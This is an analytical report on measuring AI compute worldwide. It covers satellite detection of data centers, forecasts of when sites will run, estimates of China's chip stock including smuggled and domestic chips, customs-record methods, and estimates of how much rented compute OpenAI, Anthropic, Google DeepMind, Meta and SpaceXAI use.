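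Their doubts are more convincing about finding sites, which is necessary for tracking the spread of compute. The Federation of American Scientists itself considers ordinary satellite images poorly suited to identifying data centers from scratch. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds that such images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from other kinds. Thermal images have the same weakness. The one in *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* shows a large computing site in Rockdale, Texas, but the site mines Bitcoin.

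A government can therefore use satellites to date and measure a site it already suspects, but it shouldn't assume that it has found every site.

### How much warning a site gives

Land clearing is the first sign a satellite can detect. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. Reaching a gigawatt takes between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction, with xAI's 12-month plan for Colossus 2 at the short end. The Federation of American Scientists cites an industry norm of 18 to 30 months, but that includes planning before anyone clears land.

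The estimate of when a data center will start operating becomes more certain as construction progresses. When the roof is finished, the data center is usually about five months from operating, but Epoch AI moves the date back if the cooling or power equipment hasn't appeared by then. Tracking chip components gives three to five months' notice of new capacity but no location, while watching a construction site can give a year or more, along with an address and often an owner.

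Data centers add capacity in large steps. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 went from zero capacity in early September 2025 to the equivalent of 280,000 H100s six weeks later. An agency that updated its estimates once a year could miss several such steps.

Epoch AI's forecasts from November 2025 are now old enough to compare with its later estimates:

| Site | Forecast in November 2025 | Later estimate |
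|---|---|---|
| Fairwater Wisconsin | First phase running in March 2026, whole site by September 2027 | First phase running by mid-April 2026, whole site in the second quarter of 2028 |
| Colossus 2 | 1 gigawatt of facility power in February 2026, and 1.4 million H100e that year | 560,000 H100e in April 2026, 1.11 million in November |
| Stargate Abilene | 1 gigawatt of facility power in July 2026 | 510,000 H100e in May 2026, 1.02 million in November |

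The near-term forecast for Fairwater was off by weeks at most, but completion of the whole site has slipped by more than six months. In April, Colossus 2 had half of its November capacity, which is well short of a gigawatt if power per chip was the same. These few cases suggest that officials can plan around a date a few months away but should treat dates further out as the earliest likely ones.

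Plans can also change after a company files for permits. When Microsoft paused construction on Fairwater's second phase in January 2025, only later images could show that work had stopped, because the permits described what the company intended when it filed them. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) still projects that Fairwater will become the largest site it tracks, at about 2,263 megawatts of IT power.

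Since mid-2024, the record for the largest site has doubled every ten months by IT power (about 2.3-fold a year) and every seven months by compute (about 3.3-fold a year). Compute has grown faster because newer chips do more calculations per watt. The compute trend is based on only ten record-setting data points. When Epoch AI simulated the errors in them, most results fell between 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold a year, or a doubling every five to ten months.

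For the next year or two, a government can predict the size of the largest AI data center better from a list of construction sites than from the compute trend. Extending the trend to the middle of 2027 puts the largest at nearly 3 million H100e. But Epoch AI reviewed the sites that could plausibly take the record and concluded that none would be much larger than Colossus 2, at 1.1 million H100e, until the second half of that year. It then expects several much larger sites within a few months, which would bring the record back to the trend.

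### Small, unusual and hidden sites

Epoch AI looks mainly for sites that will reach about 100 megawatts of IT power. That threshold once excluded few important sites, but chips now provide more compute per watt. At Abilene's ratio of compute to power, a 90-megawatt site would hold about 110,000 H100 equivalents, more than the largest AI data center had in September 2024. Sites of that size can fit inside existing industrial buildings and attract little press coverage.

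Thermal images might help with smaller sites. The Uruguayan outlet Amenaza Roboto examined 25 years of satellite data and found a heat island around a data center of only 12 megawatts, according to reporting published by the Pulitzer Center. But the journalists already knew the data center's location, which made the task easier than searching a whole country for an unknown site.

Even sharp satellite images show little about some large data centers. Epoch AI notes that Amazon's standard data center can house tens of thousands of Trainium chips but has no obvious cooling fans outside. Epoch AI's cooling model doesn't cover this design, so analysts need permits, company statements or chip counts instead. Epoch AI expects the design to become less practical as chips draw more power in less space.

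Satellite images show even less about who is using a site. xAI built Colossus 1 to train its own models, but Epoch AI's June 2026 data list Anthropic as the site's user, a change that would not have been visible in images of the roof.

So far, all of these are sites whose owners had no particular reason to hide them. A state trying to evade an agreement could build underground, spread its chips across many ordinary buildings, or put them in a hidden room at a declared site. Researchers who study how to verify AI treaties have proposed several ways to respond:

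- Watching for heat. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) considers infrared imaging particularly promising because the heat of so many chips is hard to mask. A data center that runs day and night may also stay within a narrow temperature range, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*.
- Watching the power grid, either with measuring devices or with grid data obtained through espionage. This works best for large sites, and finding smaller ones may take more precise methods.
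- Detecting the digging. Intelligence agencies already use geophysical sensors to find underground construction.
- Checking suppliers' records and inspecting suspect sites. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that data centers need many specialized components besides chips, and suggests comparing buildings with their declared designs to rule out hidden rooms.

Hiding a gigawatt site from all of these would be difficult, because its builders would have to conceal a year or more of construction, a power supply large enough for a city and constant heat. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that satellites could detect the work of building and installing servers even on the seabed, where depth and dispersal weaken the heat signal.

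Splitting the same capacity among dozens of small sites would make each one easier to hide, but it would also slow the links between the chips. Slower links hinder a single large training run much more than they hinder running many copies of a finished model. Satellite surveillance is therefore better for detecting a secret attempt to build one enormous training site than a gradual buildup of capacity to run AI agents.

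## Estimating how much AI compute each country has

To count a country's AI chips, analysts first have to decide which chips belong to it. Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, keeps Nvidia chips in Malaysian data centers. The Tom's Hardware article *Massive 366% chip shipment surge to Malaysia* cites media reports that the main customers of Malaysian cloud data centers are Chinese. Analysts could count one of Megaspeed's chips there toward Malaysia, where it is located; Singapore, where its owner is based; or China, if a Chinese developer rents it.

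The host government can inspect the building or cut its power, and the owner's government can make rules about who may rent the chips. But the user is the one who might train a frontier model, so use matters most for situational awareness. It is also harder to measure than location or ownership.

Other parts of the AI supply chain have the same ambiguity. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) links Swiss companies to nine positions in the chain, only one of which is in Switzerland. Vietnamese companies hold one position, while four are located in Vietnam. Liu and Turobov warn that neither company nationality nor location alone gives a government control.

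### China under different definitions

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) implies that China had legally bought or made about 1.2 million H100e by the end of 2025. Its median estimate for smuggled chips is another 660,000. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the Chinese technology and policy newsletter ChinaTalk, also includes chips abroad that Chinese users access remotely, and estimates a total of 2.8 million H100e, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million.

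| What counts as China's | H100e | Share of a world stock of 20 million |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in China that it made or bought legally | about 1.2 million | 6% |
| All chips in China, including smuggled ones | about 1.9 million | 9% |
| All chips that Chinese users can reach, including those abroad | about 2.8 million | 14% |

China's share more than doubles from the first row to the last. China's ownership is probably close to the figure in the second row, because US rules stop companies headquartered in China from buying restricted chips, even for use abroad. Renting the same chips was generally legal when Epoch AI published its estimate in April 2026. The difference between the last two rows suggests that Chinese users rent about a million H100e abroad, but this estimate is rough because the two sources disagree about smuggling. ChinaTalk lists remote access as one of its two largest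 sources of uncertainty.

China ranks second to the United States in every row, but how it compares with individual companies depends on whether rented chips abroad are counted. The five hyperscalers hold 71% of the world stock, an average of 2.8 million H100e each. All the chips in China total less than that average, but including rented chips abroad brings China roughly level with it.

ChinaTalk also published a separate estimate, inferred from the compute needed to train and serve Chinese models, which was also roughly 2.8 million. The newsletter's analysts compared results only after finishing, so the agreement is encouraging, but they say they are confident only to within an order of magnitude.

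The amount of compute China rents abroad could fall quickly. Miller's *The chip war's next battleground* reports that Washington restricted China's access to overseas data centers in November 2026. New US licensing rules for Southeast Asia followed on November 19, and Nvidia reportedly told manufacturers to pause AI server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026). A national estimate made in October may already be out of date if it included rented compute.

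China also looks much closer to the United States when the two are compared by data center power capacity. China has 24 gigawatts in operation and the United States has 56, according to SemiAnalysis figures cited in Világgazdaság's *Kína elképesztő tempót diktál az AI-versenyben* (2026). The American lead is therefore 2.3 to 1 in power, compared with about 7 to 1 in chips. Another 50 gigawatts are under construction or announced in China, where a data center typically takes 12 to 18 months to build. China's main shortage is of advanced processors to put in the buildings. An agency that estimated Chinese compute from power capacity, using American ratios of chips to megawatts, would get a number several times too high.

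### Following chips through customs

Company accounts are a poor guide to where chips end up. Nvidia reportedly records revenue by the customer's billing address rather than the goods' destination, according to Tom's Hardware's *GPU imports to Malaysia surge by 3,400% in 2025*. But customs offices record shipments across borders. In October 2026 Epoch AI released its AI Chip Imports explorer, which combines worldwide customs records with data on domestic production. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, the explorer shows that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself.

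The 10% is close to the 9% in the table above. The American figure is lower than the share US companies own. The five hyperscalers, CoreWeave and xAI together held about 78% of the world stock at the end of 2025, and they keep some of it in other countries.

Any estimate from trade records rests on a balance of this kind:

compute added = compute imported + compute produced at home − compute exported

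The first difficulty is identifying AI hardware in trade records. Nvidia files its AI servers under customs code 8471.50 and its separate accelerators and graphics cards under 8473.30, but those codes also cover ordinary computers and parts. According to the electronics trade group ECIA, the 25% US chip tariff applies to products under these codes and 8471.80 only if they meet certain performance thresholds. Trade statistics seldom include performance, so they usually can't be used to identify those products.

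Taiwan's public data are coarser still, because they stop at heading 8471, which includes laptops. Taiwan's exports to Malaysia under that heading rose from $3.4 million in March 2023 to $1.87 billion in March 2025, and laptops are very unlikely to explain a 550-fold increase. Analysts can treat the earlier trade as a baseline and attribute most of the rest to AI servers, though they can't tell from the heading which chips the servers contain.

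Customs records give values in dollars, which analysts have to convert into computing power, and the price of computing power varies widely between chips. In one US smuggling case, $2.5 billion of servers held about 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100e, which is roughly $17,700 per H100e. China also legally imported almost $18 billion of Nvidia's slower H20s, which add up to only about 220,000 H100e, or about $82,000 per H100e. An analyst who applied the first price to the H20s would estimate their computing power at about a million H100e.

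The H20 is hard to measure in H100 equivalents (H100e), as well as hard to price. ChinaTalk estimates that China's legal purchases of foreign chips total just over 460,000 H100e. The 1.5 million H20s in that total account for less than half of it, yet ChinaTalk considers the H20 arguably better than an H100 at running trained models because of its fast memory.

Exports are the other large source of error. Waugh (2026), in *Trade in AI-Related Products*, used a language model to match detailed US customs codes to the products that go into AI infrastructure. These products made up 23% of US imports in 2025, and Mexico was a key market for both imports and exports. If a chip enters the United States, goes to Mexico for assembly and returns inside a server, a count of imports alone would include it twice. Import counts also miss domestic production. A Huawei chip that goes from a Chinese factory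 to a Chinese data center never passes through customs, so analysts have to add it from production estimates.

### When two customs offices disagree

Each shipment between two countries should appear in both countries' records, and analysts call a comparison of the two "mirror data". In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz compared the records for servers. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China, a gap of $3.2 billion.

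Smuggling would produce such a gap because the exporter has to hide restricted servers from Malaysian customs, while the importer has less reason to lie because selling them is legal inside China. Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026) reports that in October 2026, Malaysian officers at Kuala Lumpur's main airport seized 30 servers worth about $12 million that had been declared as electric components. If the shipment had left, Malaysia's statistics would not have recorded it as a server export.

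The gap could also have more innocent explanations. Importing countries usually record where goods originated, while exporting countries record the destination they know about. If a Malaysian factory sells servers to a trader in Singapore who sells them on to China, Malaysia reports an export to Singapore and China reports an import from Malaysia. Goods passing through a free trade zone may never enter the export statistics. Exporters and importers can also classify the same machine differently. Freight and insurance, which import values normally include, add only a few percent, far too little to explain the difference between $0.6 billion and $3.8 billion.

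Even if the missing trade is real, some of it could be ordinary servers that China is allowed to buy. Analysts could test the rerouting explanation by looking for an equally large surplus in Malaysia's recorded exports to Singapore and Hong Kong. They could also compare the value per machine, since an AI server costs many times as much as an ordinary one. Without those checks, the gap is a good reason to investigate but only weak evidence for any particular number of AI servers.

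If all $3.2 billion were restricted AI servers, it would amount to about 180,000 H100e at the price in the US case, just over a quarter of Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling. The mirror method would miss chips that went through other countries or that smugglers mislabeled at both ends.

Manufacturers can use serial numbers to trace individual pieces of hardware to their buyers. After a rack of 72 restricted Blackwell chips turned up in a Shanghai data center, its manufacturer, Gigabyte, traced it to a Malaysian customer that had received it legally in late 2025 and had signed an agreement not to resell it to restricted destinations. The Rakyat Post reported that Malaysia's trade minister responded by urging Nvidia to name its Malaysian buyers. Malaysia is a major host of AI compute, but its government evidently did not have a full list of who was buying AI chips there.

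### Estimating smuggled chips

Epoch AI estimates that a median of 660,000 H100e had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate covers only hardware that physically entered China. It combines a model of how chips leave legitimate supply chains with a model of how dealers sell them in China.

For the first model, Epoch AI collected indictments and press investigations that give quantities. The allegations total about 282,000 H100e, and two cases make up almost 90% of that. In one, US prosecutors accuse Supermicro employees of diverting $2.5 billion of servers. The indictment says that most of the servers reached China but specifies only $510 million worth, and Epoch AI assumes that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion worth did. In the other, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, according to Bloomberg. Nvidia could account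 for only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, though nobody has proved that the rest went to China.

The calculation is roughly:

smuggled compute = alleged compute × share that reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected

Suppose a little under half of the alleged compute, about 130,000 H100e, arrived. If investigators detect a quarter of all smuggling, the total smuggled is about 530,000 H100e, which is the model's median. At a detection rate of 10% the total would be 1.3 million, and at 80% about 165,000. Epoch AI considers that range of rates plausible. The detection rate is the most important number in the model, and Epoch AI bases its middle value partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

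The resale model multiplies the number of dealers by the number of chips each one sells. The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors in 2024 and spoke to 25, while the New York Times found nearly 100 stores and spoke to 11. If 75 dealers each sold 1,600 chips a year, they would sell 120,000 a year in total, but the assumed volume per dealer ranges from about 200 to 12,000. Epoch AI then accounts for chips that bypass dealers and gets a median estimate of 700,000 H100e through 2025.

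Epoch AI combines the models by averaging random draws from each. It acknowledges that this narrows the range and raises the median, so the published range probably understates the true uncertainty.

Earlier estimates were lower. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range of about 20,000 to 800,000. ChinaTalk extended that estimate through 2025 and got 452,000 H100e. Much of the difference from Epoch AI's 660,000 arises because Epoch AI assumes that about half the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, each worth about 2.5 H100e, while ChinaTalk assumes more H100s.

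The three estimates are not fully independent, because ChinaTalk starts from the CNAS figure for 2024 and Epoch AI's resale model uses CNAS's assumptions about dealers. Only the database of alleged diversions adds much new evidence. The difference between the low and high ends is large for a government, since Epoch AI's range for smuggling puts the chips inside China at between 7% and 14% of the world stock.

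### China's own production

US export controls cannot stop China's domestic chips at a border, though controls on chipmaking machines and memory do limit their supply. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. That figure could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei has no access to foreign memory.

The 2028 figure comes from multiplying two gaps. Nvidia would have about 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei, and its chips would get about nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte, so it would produce roughly 100 times as much computing power. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as it could get from Chinese suppliers, it would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output.

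The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* goes further and claims that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would leave Huawei below half of Nvidia's output. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's numbers. If Huawei's output is now close to 4% of Nvidia's, a hundredfold increase would put it at several times Nvidia's current output. The Council must be starting from a much lower count of Huawei chips or expecting Nvidia's output to grow enormously.

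Some other estimates are also lower. IFP, a US think tank, estimates that a January 2026 US rule could allow exports of up to one million chips to China, mostly H200s, which would provide about four times the computing power of China's own 2026 production. That implies domestic production of around 250,000 H100e, less than half of what Epoch AI thinks Huawei alone sold in 2025. Part of the disagreement may be over whether to count Ascend chips that contain foreign parts.

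In all these estimates, US licensing decisions could change China's total faster than domestic chip production could. CNAS (2026) calculates that the rule would let China acquire the equivalent of nearly 900,000 H200s, which would increase the stock inside China by almost half. ChinaTalk leaves such orders out of its total because regulators have not decided on them.

### Huawei's data center at Horinger

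Satellite images can help check where Huawei's chips go. Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia had about 81,000 H100e and 170 megawatts of IT power by August 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. Builders began clearing land in October 2023, and the first AI building was running by June 2025. Analysts judged when each building started running by checking satellite images for the colored smears left by spinning fans, water vapor above the cooling towers, and cars parked outside.

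The cooling equipment in four buildings, three of them operating, could support about 286 megawatts. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports that Epoch AI compared this figure with the site's 304-megawatt substation and 230 megawatts of backup generators. Epoch AI then used Huawei's chip sales, allowing for installation time, to estimate that the operating buildings held about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs. The substation and generators provide two outside checks on the power estimate, but the chip estimate depends on uncertain figures for Huawei's sales.

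Horinger has about 18% of the IT power of Colossus 2 but 7% of its compute. Huawei's chips are less efficient, so each megawatt at Horinger supports about 40% as much compute as a megawatt at Colossus 2. Epoch AI projects that Horinger will have 141,000 H100 equivalents in early 2028. A sister campus at Wuhu could reach about 151,000 in December 2027. Together, the two campuses would have about a quarter of the compute that Colossus 2 already has.

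Horinger is one of the best-documented AI sites in China but holds only about 4% of the country's estimated chips. DeepSeek reportedly plans a site in Inner Mongolia with 160,000 of Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT chips (Hart, 2026, *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030*). At Epoch AI's conversion rate for that chip, the site would have about as much compute as Horinger has today.

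### What official statistics add

Chinese authorities publish more about computing capacity than most governments do. In Inner Mongolia, officials in the Horinger New Area, a development zone with 62 data center projects, report 146,000 petaFLOP/s of "intelligent computing", which is used mainly for AI. Inner Mongolia's total computing capacity of all kinds reached 363,000 petaFLOP/s in August 2026, nearly four times as much as two years earlier, according to ABC Color's *Mongolia Interior, la región china que pasa de la ganadería* (2026).

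Such totals are hard to compare with Western estimates unless officials state the number format. An H100 performs about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers. If the zone's total refers to 8-bit operations, it equals about 74,000 H100e, which is less than Epoch AI's estimate for the Huawei campus alone. If it refers to 16-bit operations, it equals about 148,000 H100e, and the campus would make up a little over half of it. The 16-bit reading looks more plausible, unless the official count predates the buildings that opened in 2026.

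The same ambiguity affects national plans. Hart reports that China's industry ministry is aiming for 9,800 exaFLOP/s of intelligent computing capacity by 2030. That is either 5 million or 10 million H100e. Nvidia sold 2.4 million H100e in one quarter of 2025, so even the higher figure is about a year of its sales at that pace.

Countries can also use less compute than they have installed. Tencent estimated that Chinese computing centers use less than 30% of their GPU capacity on average, according to ABC Color. If that is right, an official total of installed capacity could rise quickly while Chinese developers gained much less usable compute.

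The OECD, an organization of mostly rich democracies, has tried to help governments measure their AI compute. Its 2023 *Blueprint for Building National Compute Capacity for Artificial Intelligence* noted that many countries had written AI strategies without fully assessing whether they had enough compute. The paper offered a framework for planning but did not count the chips in each country.

A more direct method uses cloud companies' catalogs, which list the chips available in each region. Researchers led by Vili Lehdonvirta at Oxford used information about GPUs for hire and found them in only 30 countries, TIME reported. The OECD later developed a similar count of public cloud compute. This method shows where a startup or university can rent AI chips, which is useful for industrial policy. It would be of little use to a government looking for frontier developers, because it misses private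 sites such as Colossus 2 and doesn't show how many chips a region has, which might be a hundred or a hundred thousand.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, counted individual machines instead. The United States had about 75% of the computing performance in their dataset and China about 15%. Those shares resemble the customs results, but the resemblance may be partly luck, because the dataset covered only an estimated 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. It lacked many Chinese machines, whose owners disclose especially little, and this would make China's share too low, but it also lacked many American machines, which would have the opposite effect.

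A Federal Reserve (2026) analysis built on Epoch AI's data treats its figures for Chinese compute as lower bounds because they include only verified systems. The analysis leaves China out of its chart of planned AI clusters through 2030 because the Federal Reserve had too little information about Chinese projects.

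## Working out which developers use rented cloud compute

Like Chinese developers, OpenAI and Anthropic depend on other companies' chips. They own almost none of the hardware they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*. A list of chip owners attributes all of this rented hardware to the cloud companies, so two of the world's leading AI developers barely appear in it.

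Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs, the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta, pose the opposite problem because they use only part of the compute their parent companies own. The parent companies own millions of H100e, but Google rents much of its compute to other companies, and both parents also use AI chips to run the recommender systems that choose which posts and advertisements people see.

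Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026), a dataset launched in September, estimates how much compute each of these four developers can use. It also covers SpaceXAI, as xAI has been called since SpaceX bought it. The estimates count all chips available to a developer, including any that sit idle.

### OpenAI's gigawatts

OpenAI is the only frontier developer that has published its capacity for several years in a row. It gave its power capacity as 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and an expected 1.9 at the end of 2025. To convert the last figure into chips, Epoch AI first allows for three possible errors in it:

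- OpenAI rounded to the nearest 0.1 gigawatts, so the true figure could be up to 50 megawatts higher or lower.
- OpenAI didn't specify whether it meant IT power or total facility power. Epoch AI gives IT power a 90% chance. Otherwise, the true IT power is lower by a factor of 1.1 to 1.7.
- OpenAI's own total could be slightly wrong. Epoch AI multiplies it by 0.9 to 1.2, with a median of 1.04.

With these corrections, the median IT power is 1,950 megawatts, with a 90% range of 1,441 to 2,291.

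The next step is to work out which chips that power ran. An H100 needs about 1,450 watts, including its share of the server and network. A Blackwell chip needs about 2,090 watts but counts as 2.53 H100e. The 1,950 megawatts would have powered about 1.34 million H100e if OpenAI had used only H100s, or about 2.36 million if it had used only Blackwells.

OpenAI doesn't publish its mix of chips, so Epoch AI infers it from Nvidia's sales. OpenAI reportedly rents on contracts that last several years, which means that chips stay in its fleet once they arrive. Epoch AI therefore assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched what Nvidia was selling outside China, after a delay of half a quarter to two quarters for installation. The year-end medians in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) imply these additions:

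| Period | Power added | H100e added | H100e per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to the end of 2023 | 200 MW | 103,000 | about 520 |
| 2024 | 400 MW | 283,000 | about 710 |
| 2025 | 1,300 MW | 1,357,000 | about 1,040 |
| Total | 1,900 MW | 1,743,000 | about 920 |

The estimate of OpenAI's computing power at the end of 2025 is 1.74 million H100 equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. OpenAI's power capacity grew 9.5-fold in two years, but its computing power grew about 17-fold because newer chips do more computation per watt. An agency that tracked only power capacity would have underestimated the growth in computing power by almost half.

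### Checking the estimate against OpenAI's bills

OpenAI reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. Epoch AI uses these totals for a second estimate that doesn't depend on the power figures:

H100e = yearly spending rate ÷ (price per H100e-hour × 8,760 hours)

This method must use the annualized spending rate at the end of the year, which is higher than the year's total because spending was rising. If spending grew steadily, OpenAI was paying roughly $24 billion a year by December 2025. Epoch AI's median estimate from this method is 1.64 million H100e, with a 90% range of 1.14 to 2.41 million. The median implies a price of just under $1.70 per H100e per hour.

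The two medians for 2025 differ by only 6%. Those for the end of 2024 are much further apart, at 506,000 H100e from spending and 384,000 from power, although the ranges overlap. Epoch AI prefers the power method because OpenAI disclosed its capacity at a particular date, whereas an annual bill doesn't show how much was spent in December. The close match for 2025 is reassuring, but the gap for 2024 suggests that it was partly luck.

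Another clue comes from Nvidia's annual report, which mentions that one "AI research and deployment company", which is how OpenAI describes itself, accounted for a "meaningful amount" of Nvidia's revenue by renting from Nvidia's customers. OpenAI's 1.74 million H100e would be about 13% of all the Nvidia computing power sold by the end of 2025. Companies often disclose a customer when it passes 10% of revenue, but Nvidia did not give a percentage.

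The assumption that OpenAI uses almost only Nvidia chips will soon be false. *TensorWave OpenAI deal* (Dina, 2026) reports that OpenAI will rent 457 megawatts of AMD chips for six years from the cloud company TensorWave. The chips will be spread over several data centers and should all be running by early 2028, according to ServerNews' *OpenAI арендует у TensorWave 457 МВт ИИ-мощностей на базе AMD Instinct*. OpenAI has also started leasing whole sites, including a 10-gigawatt campus (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*). A company that leases a building may own the chips inside it or rent those too, so analysts will have to check who owns the chips at each site.

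### Anthropic and its rival's memo

Anthropic has not published its power capacity. Epoch AI relies on a memo in which OpenAI told investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025, about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity. Because the figure comes from a competitor, Epoch AI gives it a wide range of 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts.

About half of the 1,377 megawatts probably ran Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which provide 754 H100 equivalents (H100e) per megawatt. The rest ran Nvidia chips and Google TPUs, which provide about 977. The average is about 865 H100e per megawatt, for a total of 1.19 million H100e, with a 90% range of 842,000 to 1.72 million. Raising Trainium2's share from 20% to 80% lowers the median only modestly, from 1.3 million to 1.11 million.

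Anthropic reportedly paid $6.8 billion for cloud compute in 2025, 42% of what OpenAI paid, which suggests a smaller fleet. Epoch AI offers four possible explanations for the gap between 42% and 75%.

The first is timing, since Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year. Epoch AI notes elsewhere that Anthropic reportedly spent around $3 billion in the first quarter of 2026, a rate of $12 billion a year. That is about half of OpenAI's estimated rate in December, so timing accounts for only part of the gap.

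Cheaper chips could account for most of the rest. To rent 1.19 million H100e for $12 billion a year, Anthropic would have to pay about $1.15 per H100e-hour, a third less than OpenAI. This is plausible because Trainium and TPU chips cost less than Nvidia's. SemiAnalysis estimates that a TPUv7 costs 44% less per hour to run than a GB200 with similar speed.

Anthropic's chips also do less work per watt, so three-quarters of OpenAI's power gives Anthropic only 68% of OpenAI's compute. The companies' accounts, or the memo, may also count different things. If Anthropic paid the same price as OpenAI, its $12 billion would rent only about 820,000 H100 equivalents, just below the bottom of Epoch AI's range.

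OpenAI presumably did not want to make a rival look bigger to OpenAI's own investors, so if the memo is biased, Anthropic's true capacity is more likely above 1.4 gigawatts than below. A higher capacity would make the low spending even harder to explain.

Data centers provide a check that doesn't depend on OpenAI's memo or the bills. Amazon's Project Rainier is a group of sites built to supply Anthropic. Its Indiana campus had about 700,000 Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, or 470,000 H100e. A site in Mississippi had about another 200,000 H100e, though it is less certain that Anthropic was the only user. Together the two sites support an estimate of 500,000 to 700,000 H100e for Anthropic. Anthropic also rented many Nvidia chips and TPUs, so a total above 1 million H100e is credible, but roughly half of that total still depends on the memo.

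The growth rate of Anthropic's compute is even less certain than its size. Epoch AI's only estimate for the end of 2024 is based on spending and comes to 209,000 H100e. Comparing that with the 1.19 million estimated for the end of 2025 suggests that Anthropic's compute grew 5.7-fold in a year. Estimating both years from spending, with OpenAI's implied price for 2025, would give growth of about 3.9-fold.

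### Laboratories inside larger companies

Analysts know fairly well how much compute Google has, so the main difficulty is working out how much of it Google DeepMind uses. Google owned about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI thinks 3.4 million of them were running. Google's chief financial officer has said that about half of its AI compute goes to its cloud business. Some of that half runs DeepMind's Gemini models, because businesses buy access to them through the cloud division.

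Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind used 35% of the cloud half of Google's running fleet and 57% of the internal half, or 46% of the total (1.58 million H100e). Both percentages are largely guesses. Spending figures give them some support. Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent $16.8 billion in 2025 on a budget line that is mostly shared AI research, while OpenAI spent $19 billion on research and development that year. But SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepMind's training alone took about 40% of Google's compute. If half of the fleet served the cloud business, that would leave only a tenth for search, advertising and Google's own chatbot.

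Meta's figure has the same weakness. Epoch AI assigns about half of the 1.7 million H100e that Meta had running to Meta Superintelligence Labs and most of the rest to recommender systems. The evidence for this split includes an estimate by SemiAnalysis and offhand remarks on a podcast. Meta disclosed only that most of its 2025 capital spending would go to its core business. Epoch AI adds about 90,000 H100e for chips that Meta may have rented.

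SpaceXAI's compute is much easier to estimate because most of it was in the company's two Colossus data centers, and SpaceX has published details of both. Epoch AI's estimates for all five developers in December 2025 are as follows.

| Developer | Median H100e | 90% range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Its own power disclosures |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google's chips and a guess at DeepMind's share |
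| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | OpenAI's memo and Amazon's sites |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta's chips and a guess at the laboratory's share |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Company statements about two sites |

The SpaceXAI row comes from the dataset's announcement. The documentation gives 635,000, with a range of 587,000 to 787,000.

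These ranges don't show whether OpenAI or DeepMind had more compute. If the errors in the two estimates are independent, OpenAI had about a 60% chance of being ahead. On the same assumption, OpenAI had a little over a 90% chance of being ahead of Anthropic, and Meta had a similar chance of being ahead of SpaceXAI. The odds that Anthropic was ahead of Meta were only about two to one.

The errors are not fully independent, however, and Epoch AI warns against judging a ranking only by whether two ranges overlap. OpenAI supplied the power figures for itself and Anthropic. If it was quoting total facility power, it probably did so for both companies, and the correction would lower both estimates. OpenAI also raised about 50% more money than Anthropic by the end of 2025. Epoch AI therefore considers Anthropic "almost certainly well behind" OpenAI at that date, even though their ranges overlap.

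### What changed in 2026

The ranking for December 2025 is probably out of date. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, about 280,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2. Project Rainier's Indiana campus added about 200,000 more in the first half of the year. These additions alone would bring Anthropic to about 1.67 million H100e, close to what OpenAI had six months earlier. But OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times its 2025 total. Some outside forecasts put both companies at 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026, which would leave no clear leader.

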